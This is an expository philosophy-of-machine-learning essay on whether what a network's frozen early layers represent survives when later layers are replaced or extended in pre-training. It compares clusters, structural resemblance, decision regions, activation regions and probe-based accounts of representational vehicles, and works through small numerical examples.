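# Whether representational content survives when a network's early layers are moved or extended, and what that says about pre-training

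## Layers, pre-training and the question of what is carried over

Pre-training builds a neural network in two steps. Engineers first train a network on one task, usually a large and general one, and then reuse its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for another task. Many image classifiers and almost all large language models are built with some version of this procedure. The usual explanation of why it works is that the early part of the first network already represents things that matter for the second task, such as edges in a photograph or the grammar of a sentence. But some philosophers and neuroscientists hold that what one part of a system represents depends on how later parts use it, and the procedure changes those later parts. Some terms from engineering and philosophy will make it easier to discuss whether both views can be right.

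### A network as a chain of layers

A feedforward network is a chain of layers, and each layer is a row of units, each holding one number, its activation. To compute a unit's activation, the computer multiplies every activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. For a whole layer, this is an affine map, Wa + b, where a is the list of incoming activations, W a table of weights and b a list of biases. Affine maps can stretch, turn, flatten and shift a space, but they cannot bend it. A chain of affine maps is itself an affine map, so a deep network made only of them could do nothing that a single layer could not.

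So each layer also applies a simple nonlinear function to each of its units. The most common choice is ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) gives the whole step in one line:

a⁽ˡ⁾ = σ(W⁽ˡ⁾a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾)

Here l numbers the layers and σ is the nonlinear function. The output layer usually has a different σ, such as one that turns scores into probabilities.

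In a layer with two inputs and two units, the first unit might compute x₁ − x₂ and the second x₂ − x₁ + 1. The input (3, 1) then gives 2 and −1, which ReLU turns into (2, 0). The input (1, 3) gives −2 and 3, which become (0, 3). Each result is a point in a plane with one axis for each unit, and this plane is the layer's activation space. A layer of a thousand units has an activation space of a thousand dimensions, and each input still gives one point in it.

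In the layer above, the second unit stays at zero whenever x₁ exceeds x₂ by at least 1. For these inputs, the layer computes (x₁ − x₂, 0), which is an affine map. More generally, the weights of a ReLU network of any size divide the input space into convex polytopes, which are flat-sided regions without dents, and the network acts as a single affine map on each one (Cavalieri, Kirby and colleagues, 2020).

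Each layer takes in only the output of the layer before it, so the whole network is a set of nested functions, which is how Duede (2023) writes it in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*. One can split the network at any layer into H, the early layers up to that point, and T, the later layers, so that the network computes T(H(x)). H(x) is a point in the activation space at the split, and it is T's only input. If H sends two photographs to the same point, no choice of T can tell them apart. The layers of a language model hold a list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) and mix these lists with one another, but the same split works if one treats all the lists together as the point.

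### Pre-training, freezing and fine-tuning

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes training as the gradual adjustment of a network's weights to lower a loss function, a number that measures how badly the network does at its task. Training from random weights takes many examples. Suppose a mycologist has two thousand photographs of twelve mushroom species, too few to train a network from scratch. She can take a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and replace its thousand-unit output layer with a twelve-unit one. The new layer starts with random weights, and she trains it on her photographs. In the terms above, she has kept H and replaced T, which here is a single layer.

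She also has to decide whether to freeze the weights in H, keeping them fixed while the new layer trains, or fine-tune them, letting the new training change them too. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes the general method, which is to copy the first n layers of a trained network, start the remaining ones from random weights, and train on the new task. Their networks had eight layers, so the mycologist's case is n = 7. They say the choice between freezing and fine-tuning depends on the amount of data. With many weights and few examples, fine-tuning tends to fit the quirks of those examples, so people freeze the copied layers. With plenty of data they fine-tune, and with a very large dataset there is little reason to transfer anything.

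If H is frozen, the old and new networks have exactly the same point at the cut for any photograph. Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee this, because it may move the points.

For language models the first task is next-token prediction. Given "To be or not to", the network should assign a high probability to "be", and engineers repeat this over trillions of words of text and code. The product is a base model, which, as Millière and Buckner note, continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. To make a chatbot, engineers fine-tune it on examples of prompts with good responses, and then again on human rankings of its answers. Usually nobody removes a layer here: the output layer goes on assigning probabilities to the same tokens, and the new training may shift weights anywhere in the network. This makes the chatbot a messier case than the mushroom classifier, since no line divides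 what engineers kept from what they changed. (An engineer who wanted to sort e-mails by topic could of course do what the mycologist did, and put a small new output layer on a frozen language model.)

### Vehicle and content

People often describe this as "features" transferring from one task to another, but the word can refer either to things inside a network or to things in the world. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's essay on the forum LessWrong, collects examples of both uses from interpretability research, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs. In a well-known 2020 paper on circuits, Olah and colleagues write that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of things inside a network. The same paper also counts the heads of dogs, which are things in the world, among dog-related features. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues mostly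 use the word for things in the world, such as the colour red or a dog snout, but occasionally use it for a direction in activation space.

Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, define a vehicle as an internal symbol, signal or aspect of activity whose function is to encode content, and content as the task-relevant external condition that the vehicle represents. They point out that researchers can then ask separately what a model represents and which parts of it do the representing. Some machine-learning work already separates the two. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) uses "feature" strictly for a property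 of the input, "representation" for a pattern of activity across units, and "computational role" for a feature's downstream contribution to the output.

"The features transferred" can therefore mean two things. It can mean that the same photographs still produce the same activations, which is trivially true of frozen layers because their weights have not changed. It can also mean that those activations still represent what they did before, which is a claim about content and cannot be established from the unchanged weights alone.

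A comment on the LessWrong essay raises a subtler ambiguity, which is whether features are identified by their local statistics or by their effect on the whole computation. For example, a tight cluster of activations can be found by examining H alone and remains whatever later layers follow, but a feature identified by its effect on the output may disappear when T is removed.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes inserting an activation pattern from one language model, Qwen2, into another, Phi-3. The insertion reproducibly shifted Phi-3's output towards the neighbourhood associated with the original input, relative to a negative control, but the text that Phi-3 then freely generated diverged from the source's content. The paper concludes that the vehicle transferred without the content. On this reading, the two can be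 separated in practice, but the result covers only one pair of models, and the paper uses a generous standard that counts any pattern with the right sort of causal effect as a vehicle.

### Two claims that do not fit together

The puzzle comes from two claims, each of which looks reasonable alone:

- Pre-training succeeds because the early layers already represent things that are useful for the new task.
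- What an early layer represents depends on what the later layers do with it.

The case for the claim about usefulness starts with Yosinski and colleagues' observation that networks trained on natural photographs nearly always learn a similar first layer of striped patches (Gabor filters) and blobs of colour, whatever the dataset and almost whatever the training objective. They called such features general, and called last-layer units, which each stand for one class, specific. The usual account of language models is similar. As Landau and Keren (2026) observe in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, people commonly attribute these models' generality to rich internal representations that engineers can adapt to many tasks. The rule that earlier layers are more general needs correcting, however. *Rethinking Two Consensuses of the Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) found that in nearly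 all of its comparisons the first two layers transferred poorly and the layers after them transferred best. This changes where the useful layers are but does not affect the explanation itself.

The claim that content depends on later layers comes from a problem about error. Millière and Buckner use the example of a frog with a neural state that is usually caused by flies but occasionally by bees. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents fly-or-bee, and error is impossible. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and Landau and Keren take it to show that correlation alone cannot determine content. In response, according to Millière and Buckner, most theories have converged on two conditions: the vehicle must carry information about what it represents, and the system must use that information in its further processing.

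Landau and Keren give the example of a language model completing "The keys to the cabinet", where "are" is right and "is" is wrong. If a simple classifier can tell from the activations that the subject is plural, the activations contain that information. If erasing the information makes the model choose the wrong verb, the model was using it. They therefore say that content depends partly "on what the system is set up to do with that state". *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (2018) similarly takes the claim that a brain region represents something to mean that the region contains information about it and that this information serves the regions that receive its signals.

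Suppose that one unit in the mycologist's frozen H becomes active for round red surfaces with contrasting spots. The old output layer used it almost entirely to raise the score for "ladybird", and the new output layer uses it to raise the score for fly agaric. If the unit represented ladybirds because of how the old output layer used it, it no longer does. Just after she attaches the new layer, its weights are random, so it makes no sensible use of the unit, and by the second claim the unit's content should be unsettled. But the explanation of pre-training requires the content to be in place at that point, because the content is supposed to be the head start. Perhaps the unit represented red-with-spots all along, which served both tasks, but then someone has to explain what gave it that content when it was used almost entirely for ladybirds.

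Machine-learning researchers rarely worry about this, mostly because they mean less by "represent". Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort the uses of the word into three levels in *Use and usability*. At the lowest level, an internal state represents anything it carries information about, so any non-constant function of the data is a representation of the data. At the next level, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or be in a format that something downstream could easily use, such as one from which a linear classifier can extract it. Only the third level requires the system to actually use the information.

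There is no puzzle at the lowest level, since a frozen H carries whatever information it carried before. But this explains little of the mycologist's success, because the raw pixels carry at least as much information as H(x). The middle level, usable information, is more promising, and Baker and colleagues give an example that closely resembles pre-training. A rat's internal state that records the texture of a maze's walls is useless for finding the food but becomes useful if the rat wants to climb out, even though the state itself is the same. On that view, the early layers could be useful for a new task before anything uses them, but it is an open question whether usable information is enough to count as content.

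The first operation to judge replaces the later layers, so that T(H(x)) becomes T′(H(x)), as with the new output layer. The second keeps the old network whole and adds layers that take its output as input, giving U(T(H(x))). Suppose the mycologist finishes her classifier and then adds a layer that turns its twelve species into "edible" and "poisonous". T still does everything it did with the points from H. But an early unit that served to separate two poisonous species may now make no difference to the final answer, and it is unclear whether it still represents the difference between them.

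To judge whether content survived such a move, one should first decide what counts as the vehicle. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, warn that vehicles "do not come pre-packaged". Candidates include single units, directions and sets of points in activation space. The philosopher Nicholas Shea suggested the last of these, which *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers but finds too narrow for some contents. Some candidates depend only on H and others also on T, so how the move can affect the vehicle depends largely on which definition is used. The next step is to work out that effect. Only then can one choose a test, because the new network's accuracy shows that T′ can use something in H(x), but not whether it is the old content. The explanation of pre-training should come last because it depends on the answers to all of these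 questions.

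## Deciding what counts as the vehicle

A single point in activation space makes a poor vehicle. A network maps two photographs of the same fly agaric to slightly different points, and a second network with different starting weights would map both to entirely different places. Philosophers have therefore proposed more general vehicles, some of which depend so heavily on T that a transplant can remove the vehicle without moving any point.

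### Clusters

In 2007 Nicholas Shea listed four things that a representational account of a neural network should do. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, a philosophy thesis that compares several such accounts, gives the list:

- It should capture some underlying property of how the network performs its task.
- It should abstract away from particular weights and activations.
- Different networks trained on the same task should be able to share the property.
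- It should help explain why a network gets new samples right.

Shea proposes that the vehicle is a cluster. To find clusters, one runs the inputs through H, plots the resulting points, and looks for groups whose members are close to each other and far from the other points. The vehicle is the region such a group occupies, counting only inputs the network classifies correctly.

Two networks share a cluster if they group the same inputs together, even if their layers have different numbers of units. One cluster can have a counterpart in another network even if its neighbours have none. If H sends a new photograph into an existing cluster, T treats it much like the training photographs there, even if its pixels match nothing in the training set. A cluster can also track something that has no output label of its own. For example, a mushroom classifier might have one cluster for young, round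 fly agarics and another for old, flat ones, but give both the same label.

T matters in two ways, even though finding clusters by looking at points seems to involve only H. First, only correctly classified inputs count, and correctness depends on the output, so a new T can change which points count. Second, and more importantly, Townsend reports that for Shea a cluster in a hidden layer (any layer between input and output) has content only in virtue of the contents of the output layer. Shea's *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), which contains an earlier version of the proposal, also gives both inputs and outputs a part in fixing content. For a transplant with frozen layers, the account therefore predicts that the old groups of points stay the same while their content is open to change. Anyone who claims that a cluster survived should also name the inputs,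 because mushroom photographs may form groups that the ImageNet photographs never formed.

The weakness of this approach lies in drawing the boundary between clusters. Shea acknowledged that there is no settled way to do it, and his illustration, with two neat clumps and a wide gap, makes it look easier than it is. Townsend plotted four small networks trained to sort five colours and found the points crowded into the corners and along the edges of the space, without a clear gap between some neighbouring groups. A clustering program will still draw a boundary there, but changing its settings may move the boundary.

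Larger networks give more encouraging results. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) ran the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN on activations from InceptionV1, an image classifier, and GPT-2, an early language model. Most clusters had a single recognisable theme, such as one type of animal, strings of DNA or a particular emotional state. Because people judged the themes by looking at examples, the results are better evidence that clusters often correspond to something meaningful to humans than that they function as units in the network.

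Townsend reports another worry from the philosopher Jon Opie, that a network processes one point at a time, never a whole region, so a region as such cannot cause anything. Townsend suggests reading the proposal as the claim that every point in the region is a vehicle and that all of them have exactly the same content. That seems a reasonable fix, but it commits the cluster account to treating differences within a cluster as meaningless, which Opie's own account denies.

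### Distances between points

Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie start with maps. If city A is closer to B than to C, the dot for A is closer to the dot for B than to the dot for C. The corresponding relations can be of different kinds. On a weather map, the spacing of the isobars, a distance on paper, represents how steeply air pressure changes. O'Brien and Opie call this second-order resemblance. It requires that at least some of the vehicles map one-to-one to objects, and at least some relations among the vehicles map one-to-one to relations among the objects. Whenever one of those relations holds between vehicles, the corresponding relation must hold between their objects.

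They admit that this is a weak condition, since "some" can be very few. They say that in a trained network, the vehicles are the individual points and the relevant relations are the distances between them. Paul Churchland had a similar idea and paid particular attention to prototypes, the typical or average points for each category. On both views, two photographs in the same cluster can differ slightly in content because their points are at different distances from the other points.

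Distances can also be used to compare networks whose layers differ in size. In Laakso and Cottrell's method, one gives both networks the same inputs, measures the distance between every pair of the resulting points in each network, and computes the correlation between the two lists of distances. Suppose three photographs lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 from one another in a two-unit layer, and at 10, 20 and 30 in a fifty-unit layer. The correlation is 1 because the arrangement is the same apart from its scale.

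Townsend used this method to test the accounts on 660 small networks that sorted colours. The inputs were measurements of how strongly a colour chip reflects light at each wavelength. The chips came from the Munsell system, which arranges colours by hue, lightness and saturation as people judge them. One dataset had 627 chips in five hues, measured at 61 wavelengths, and the other had 1,269 chips in ten hues, measured at 421. Some networks learned to name the hue, some the lightness (eight levels) and some the saturation (seven levels). Each network had one hidden layer of 2 to 25 units. On average, they got at least 98% of the chips right for hue and lightness, and about 90% for saturation.

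The average correlations for the smaller dataset were:

| Comparison | Hue | Lightness | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input layer and hidden layer, all chips | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Hidden layers of two networks with the same task, all chips | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| The same, only chips within one category | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Prototypes in the hidden layer and the Munsell arrangement | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

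So networks with different sizes and starting weights arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and for the hue and saturation tasks this arrangement was very different from the input's. Networks with different tasks agreed much less, although they saw the same chips. The agreement was 0.17 between hue and lightness, 0.33 between lightness and saturation, and 0.57 between hue and saturation. Results on the larger dataset were similar.

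Townsend concludes that structural resemblance explains these networks more fully than clusters or decision regions do, and that the results contradict Shea's claim that relations between clusters are unimportant. The first conclusion is reasonable if the aim is to describe everything regular about the hidden layer. The second goes too far. Shea claimed that a cluster's relations to other clusters do not determine its content, which can be true even if those relations are orderly. Townsend also grants that the networks do not explicitly use these relations. The output layer only has to distinguish red from purple, and it can do so without using the fact that red is nearer to purple than to green. Townsend calls this extra structure "unexploited content", a phrase from the philosopher Robert Cummins.

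The match of 0.89 to 0.95 with the Munsell arrangement is also a little less impressive than it looks, because five hues evenly spaced on a circle have only two different distances between them, one for neighbours and one for all other pairs. The ten-hue networks faced a harder test and scored 0.97. Some of the order also probably came from the input spectra. When Townsend averaged the raw spectra by category, the arrangement of these averages already correlated at 0.76 to 0.88 with the hidden prototypes. Comparing the input averages directly with the Munsell arrangement would show how much of the order was already in the input.

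In *Representation in LLMs*, Mallory states a condition that many philosophers treat as decisive, that a relation between vehicles represents a relation between things only if some operations exploit it. If none do, the system has what he calls an analogue format, where the structure of the vehicles mirrors some structure in the world, but it has no structural representation. Under this condition, whether the distances represent anything depends on T after all, because T contains the operations.

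For a transplant, plain resemblance is about the most permissive definition possible, because frozen layers keep every distance between the old inputs, and so preserve the resemblance to the old domain under any later layers. Mallory's condition also requires the new layers to compute with those distances. Neither definition guarantees that the arrangement suits the new task. Townsend's figure of 0.17 suggests that a hue network's hidden layer would give a lightness task an arrangement that lightness training would not have produced. The arrangements agreed well when the tasks were closely related, with a correlation of 0.90 between networks that sorted five hues and networks that sorted ten, measured on the chips they shared.

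For language models, it is less clear what the points are supposed to resemble. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) asks what it would take for these models to represent anything on such an account, given that many of them are trained only on text and take in and produce only text.

### Decision regions

A definition that uses T from the start avoids the boundary problem. In *Polytopes as vehicles of informational content in feedforward neural networks*, Azhar (2014; journal version 2016) identifies the vehicles as regions of the hidden layer's activation space that lead to a particular output. Azhar calls these decision regions polytopes, but they are different from the activation regions discussed below.

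Townsend explains the proposal with Azhar's example of a network that has two hidden units and one output unit. The output is

y = tanh(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b)

where h₁ and h₂ are the hidden activations and tanh is a smooth function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to +1. A value of y above a threshold θ₁ signals the first class, and a value below a threshold θ₂ signals the second. If θ₁ is higher than θ₂, there is a strip in between that belongs to neither. If both are 0, the two regions meet at a straight line. With w₁ = 2, w₂ = 3 and b = 0.3, the line is 2h₁ + 3h₂ + 0.3 = 0, and everything on one side of it is a vehicle for one class. A network with several output units has several such boundaries, which cut the space into smaller pieces.

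This fixes the vehicle but not yet the content. One might think that the region simply represents the class that the output unit announces, but Azhar uses a statistical rule instead, based on mutual information. This quantity measures how much one learns about one variable from another, here about the input class X from the region Y:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum has one term for every pair of a class x and a region y, and p(x, y) is the probability that an input belongs to x and lands in y. A region's content is the class with the largest term for that region.

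Azhar's illustration has ten inputs from two classes, with one input of the second class on the wrong side of the line. Suppose there are five of each. The first region then contains five inputs of the first class and one stray from the second. The term for the first class is 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.3), or about 0.37, and the term for the second is 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.3), or about −0.16, so the region represents the first class. In the second region, the second class contributes 0.4 and the first class contributes nothing. The stray input is misrepresented because it activates a region whose content is a class it doesn't belong to, so error is possible here without any appeal to what the designer wanted.

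Azhar also claims a novel solution to the disjunction problem. In the frog's case, the rule excludes fly-or-bee if the list of classes contains only flies and bees separately, because it picks exactly one class. But suppose that twenty things pass the frog, of which five are flies and one is a bee, and that the state occurs only for these six. The term for flies is then 0.25 × log₂(1 / 0.3), about 0.43. If one adds "fly or bee" to the list, its term is 0.3 × log₂(1 / 0.3), about 0.52, so the rule picks it instead. Leaving the disjunction off the list therefore needs a justification beyond the arithmetic. For a classifier, the labels of the training task provide one in practice. After a transplant there are two sets of labels, and it is not obvious which should count.

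The best argument for decision regions is that they are exact. Nobody has to choose a clustering program or judge whether a gap is wide enough, and the boundaries mark differences that affect the network's output. Decision regions are also compatible with clusters, because Shea counts only correctly classified inputs, so a cluster has to lie inside the decision region for its class. But a decision region includes a lot of empty space. Townsend notes that in some of Azhar's own examples, the points occupy only a small part of their region.

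If the vehicles are decision regions, they do not survive a transplant. Their boundaries come from T, so the mycologist removes them when she takes off the old output layer, and the new layer divides the same space along new lines. The rule then assigns contents to the new regions immediately. Even an output layer with random weights divides the space, and as long as points fall on both sides, some class will usually contribute the largest term for each side. Contents assigned this way would be a strange explanation for the success of pre-training. So someone who adopts decision regions and then concludes that the old content is gone is mostly stating a consequence of the definition.

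### Activation regions

Two sets of later layers can classify every point identically but compute the answer differently. Activation regions reflect that difference, so they depend on the details of T more than decision regions do. Black and colleagues call their approach to activation regions the polytope lens.

Many interpretability researchers take the vehicle to be a direction in activation space, and the activation's length along it to be the strength of the feature. Black and colleagues start from the objection that changing the length can change the pattern later layers receive, not just its strength. In a chain of linear maps, doubling an activation would simply double everything after it, but this can fail in a network with ReLUs and biases. Suppose the next layer has two units, which compute max(0, a₁ − a₂) and max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 1). Both units are on at the point (2, 0), but the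 second is off at (0.4, 0), which lies in the same direction and is closer to the origin. When Black and colleagues scaled up the activations that InceptionV1 produced for a photograph of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah.

So they describe a point by the on-off pattern it causes. They pick a run of layers, from layer L to layer L + K, and write 1 for each unit that is on and 0 for each that is off. The resulting string of digits is called a spline code. All points in layer L's input space with the same code form one activation region, and the chosen layers act as a single affine map throughout that region. In the small example above, (2, 0) has the code 11 and (0.4, 0) has the code 10. The codes of two regions that share a boundary differ in one digit, so the maps on the two sides are similar unless the unit for that digit has unusually large weights.

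There are far too many regions for each to have its own content. The input space of one late layer of InceptionV1 has 40,768 dimensions, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of units. *On polytopes*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, argues that listing the regions or understanding them as a whole is intractable. Black and colleagues propose that a feature is a group of nearby regions with similar maps. This is sensible, but it brings back the difficulty with clusters, because someone has to decide where each group ends.

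They drew three predictions from the idea and tested them.

The first prediction was that a direction with several unrelated meanings passes through several regions that have one meaning each. To find such regions, they clustered the spline codes, which record only which units are on, instead of the raw activations. The clusters again had recognisable themes, such as different words for groups of patients in medical trials. It is mildly surprising that the codes keep so much meaning. However, they also used a standard factoring method to extract 64 directions from a layer of the smallest GPT-2, and these were largely single-themed too. The result supports the prediction but gives little reason to prefer regions to well-chosen directions.

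The second prediction was that boundaries are denser between inputs that differ in meaning. Black and colleagues measured this density for pairs of images by counting the digits in which their codes differed and dividing by the distance between the two points. The density was higher for pairs from different classes than for pairs from the same class. The difference was small but statistically very clear, it grew in layers closer to the output, and an untrained network did not show it. This is probably the best evidence for the approach, since training seems to have put the boundaries where the meaning changes.

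The third was that scaling an activation up or down should change the predicted class where boundaries are dense. This held only partly. A dense shell of boundaries lay roughly halfway between the original point and the origin. Scaling up crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, yet the class often changed there too. Black and colleagues conclude that the boundaries mark only the inner limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

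All of this assumes ReLU. Many language models, including GPT-2, use GELU, a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative inputs, close to the input itself for large positive ones, and curved in between. A GELU unit has no exact point at which it switches on. One can still define a code by whether each unit's input is above zero, roughly as the GPT-2 experiments did, but points that share a code no longer share one affine map. The regions become approximations with blurred or curved edges. Attention, which mixes information from different tokens, complicates the approach further because it multiplies activations with one another. Black and colleagues leave open how to extend the approach to it. Decision regions remain well defined, since a smooth network still assigns a definite class to nearly every point.

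Activation regions are the strictest candidate vehicle for a transplant. New later layers give the old points new codes, and can do so even if they produce all the same classifications. Anyone who uses this definition therefore has to specify how many later layers the code covers.

### What the later layers do with the information

Another approach defines the vehicle simply and brings in T only when testing for content. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) splits a network at one layer, as in T(H(x)), and treats the whole pattern of activations that H produces for a task's inputs as the vehicle. To represent a property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, the pattern must meet the two conditions that most theories have converged on, which Harding calls information and use. Harding's third criterion, misrepresentation, requires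 that an activation could, at least in principle, represent the property incorrectly.

To measure information, Harding uses probes, small classifiers trained to read the property off the activations. If half the sentences have plural subjects, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether a given sentence's subject is plural. A probe's average loss (its cross-entropy, in bits) cannot be lower than the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. A loss of 0.2 bits on new sentences therefore guarantees at least 0.8 bits of mutual information between the activations and the property. Azhar also uses mutual information, but Harding applies it to properties that need not be output classes and does not treat it as sufficient to determine content.

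One can test whether a network uses information by reducing that information and checking whether the network does worse at its task, as in Landau and Keren's example of the plural subject. Harding also requires the edit to leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

Both parts of the instruction are hard to carry out. The same activation may also carry information about the sentence's grammatical structure, and an edit that damages that information too is weak evidence about singular and plural. No one knows in what form the later layers read the information, either. Harding uses probes in place of the later layers, and counts an edit as removing information only if it makes every plausible probe less certain. A plausible probe might have to be linear and no larger than necessary, but Harding considers the full list of conditions an open problem.

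Under Harding's criterion of misrepresentation, an activation is incorrect, roughly, if it leads later layers to process the input as though it had a property it lacks. For example, if the language model BERT wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, someone might explain the error by saying that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that a general account does not need this criterion. It also objects that Harding makes representation relative to a task, which it considers acceptable for particular applications but better avoided in general.

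Relativity to a task is useful for judging a transplant because it requires one to specify the task and shows which results carry over. Frozen layers automatically meet the information criterion for the same sentences, but one has to test use and misrepresentation again with the new later layers. Harding also argues that a single activation carries information only relative to a way of decoding it, so even an unchanged activation can carry different information if the new layers decode it differently. The paper mentions pre-training as a complication because training a model first on one objective and then on another makes its task harder to identify, but Harding does not argue from this that content is lost.

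*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) relaxes the assumption that the vehicle is a set of points. In causal abstraction, researchers write down a simple algorithm that might describe what the network does, pair its parts with parts of the network, and check that changing a part of the network has the effect the algorithm predicts. A part of the algorithm may be a stored value or a step, such as "compare the number of the subject with the number of the verb", so on this account an operation can also be a vehicle. An operation in H stays with the frozen layers, and one in T goes with T. If the operation spans the cut, neither network has all of it after the move, and an experimenter who looks only at the activations at the cut would miss the loss.

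### More than one kind of vehicle

These definitions compete only if a network has a single kind of vehicle, and Mallory argues there is no reason to expect one. Natural languages have words that refer to objects, sentences that can be true, and separate devices for turning a statement into a question or a command. He finds similar variety in language models, where directions carry some contents and distances between activations carry others. Attention heads make these distances usable by computing how well the activations of two tokens match. Some vehicles, such as the arbitrary code numbers that certain methods assign to words, share no structure with what they represent. He also distinguishes what the weights store from what the activations represent.

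Mallory distinguishes the ways a medium can vary from the ways a system's operations are sensitive to that variation, and argues that the latter make up a format. His example of a network without the right operations is an older type of language model that compresses all the text it has processed into one list of numbers. It never compares the activations for two words, so the distances between them represent nothing. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani also develop a computational view of formats. They start from what the cognitive sciences need to explain instead of from intuitions about pictures and sentences, and the formats they arrive at fit the traditional categories badly.

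If Mallory is right, content can survive a move in one kind of vehicle but not in another, at the same layer and for the same inputs. Suppose an engineer cuts a language model halfway up, freezes the lower half, and puts a linear classifier on the activations of a single token. The directions at that layer are still there, and the classifier can read them. The distances between tokens are also unchanged, but the attention heads that used to compare the tokens are gone, and nothing in the new network computes those distances.

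## Working out what a move does to the regions

In a layer of two units, one can work out each of these vehicles by hand and see what a move does to it. Suppose H turns pictures of coloured shapes into points in a plane, with the activation of the first unit, h₁, on one axis and that of the second, h₂, on the other. There are four kinds of picture, and the points for each kind form a cluster so tight that one point can stand for all of them:

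| Picture | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ | h₁ − h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Red circle | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Blue square | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Blue circle | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

The sum of the two units' activations separates the colours, and the difference separates the shapes. Both activations are above 0.5 for red pictures and below it for blue ones, so either unit alone is enough to tell red from blue, but telling squares from circles takes both units.

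### One set of points, two receivers

Receiver A is an output layer that gives one class if h₁ + h₂ is above 1 and another if it is below, so it sorts the pictures by colour. Receiver B has its boundary at h₁ = h₂, so it sorts them by shape. Freezing H and replacing A with B is a small version of the mycologist's move.

Azhar's measure, the mutual information between decision regions and input classes, shows how much this changes. Suppose the four kinds of picture are equally common. Half of all pictures are red and lie above A's line, so this pairing of colour and region contributes 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 0.5 bits. Blue pictures below the line contribute the same, and the other two pairings never occur, so the total is 1 bit. For shape, each of the four pairings covers a quarter of the pictures and contributes 0.25 × log₂(0.25 / 0.25) = 0. A's regions therefore carry 1 bit about colour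 and none about shape, while the reverse is true for B's.

The example also suggests that we don't have to choose between the old task's labels and the new task's labels after a transplant. If all four labels (red, blue, square and circle) are on the list, Azhar's rule gives the region above A's line the content "red", which scores 0.5, while either shape scores 0. It gives B's region with the larger h₁ the content "square".

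But the amount of mutual information also depends on the pictures. If 80% of the red pictures are squares and 80% of the blue ones are circles, A's regions carry 0.28 bits about shape, although A's boundary has not moved. A new task usually comes with new inputs, which could change the mutual information on their own, so a comparison before and after a transplant should use the same inputs for both networks.

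The points don't move, so the four clusters and all the distances stay the same. However, a clustering program with a coarser setting would find only two clusters, one red and one blue, because pictures that differ only in shape are 0.42 apart and pictures that differ only in colour are 0.71 apart. The red cluster lies inside one of A's regions, but B's line runs through it. Shea's clusters have to lie inside a decision region, so the two coarse clusters stop being vehicles when B replaces A, while the four fine ones still qualify.

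The content of decision regions can also change abruptly. To turn A into B gradually, one can use the boundary

h₁ + (1 − 2t)h₂ = 1 − t

and let t run from 0 to 1. Up to t = 0.625, this line separates the colours perfectly. At 0.625 it passes through the red circle and the blue square at the same moment, and after that it separates the shapes perfectly. (Real clusters have some width, so there would be a short stretch in which it did neither.) Moving t from 0 to 0.6 changes the weights a lot and the content not at all, while moving it from 0.62 to 0.63 replaces the content. The size of the change in T's weights is therefore a poor guide to whether the content of its regions survived.

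### Adding layers to a network that stays whole

Now put a layer of two ReLU units after H:

z₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1) and z₂ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)

Their boundaries, A's line and B's line, cross at (0.5, 0.5) and divide the plane into four activation regions. The red square has the code 11, the red circle 10, the blue square 01 and the blue circle 00, so each cluster is in its own region.

Another unit, z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 0.4), adds another boundary. In the red circle's region, z₂ is zero and the boundary is the line h₁ + h₂ = 1.4. In the red square's region, both units are on and the boundary is h₁ = 0.7. In the blue square's region, the boundary is h₁ − h₂ = 0.4. These three pieces join end to end, so the new boundary looks like one line that bends wherever it crosses an older one. It never enters the blue circle's region, where z₁ and z₂ are both zero and the new unit is always off. There are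 now seven regions, and only four contain pictures.

*Dissecting Deep Neural Networks* (Robinson, Rasheed and San, 2019) describes this bending for fully connected ReLU networks of any depth, and gives an algorithm that computes all the regions of small ones. It also notes that a layer without an activation function adds no boundaries, because it only multiplies the affine map in each region by one more matrix. The mycologist's linear output layer therefore makes no activation regions in H's output space, and neither did the old one. So activation regions, which looked like the strictest definition of a vehicle, do not change in the simplest kind of transplant.

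Layers added after the ones engineers keep can split activation regions but can never merge them. Each point keeps its old code and gains some extra digits, so two points whose codes already differed still have different codes. Two points that shared a code will have different codes if any of their new digits differ.

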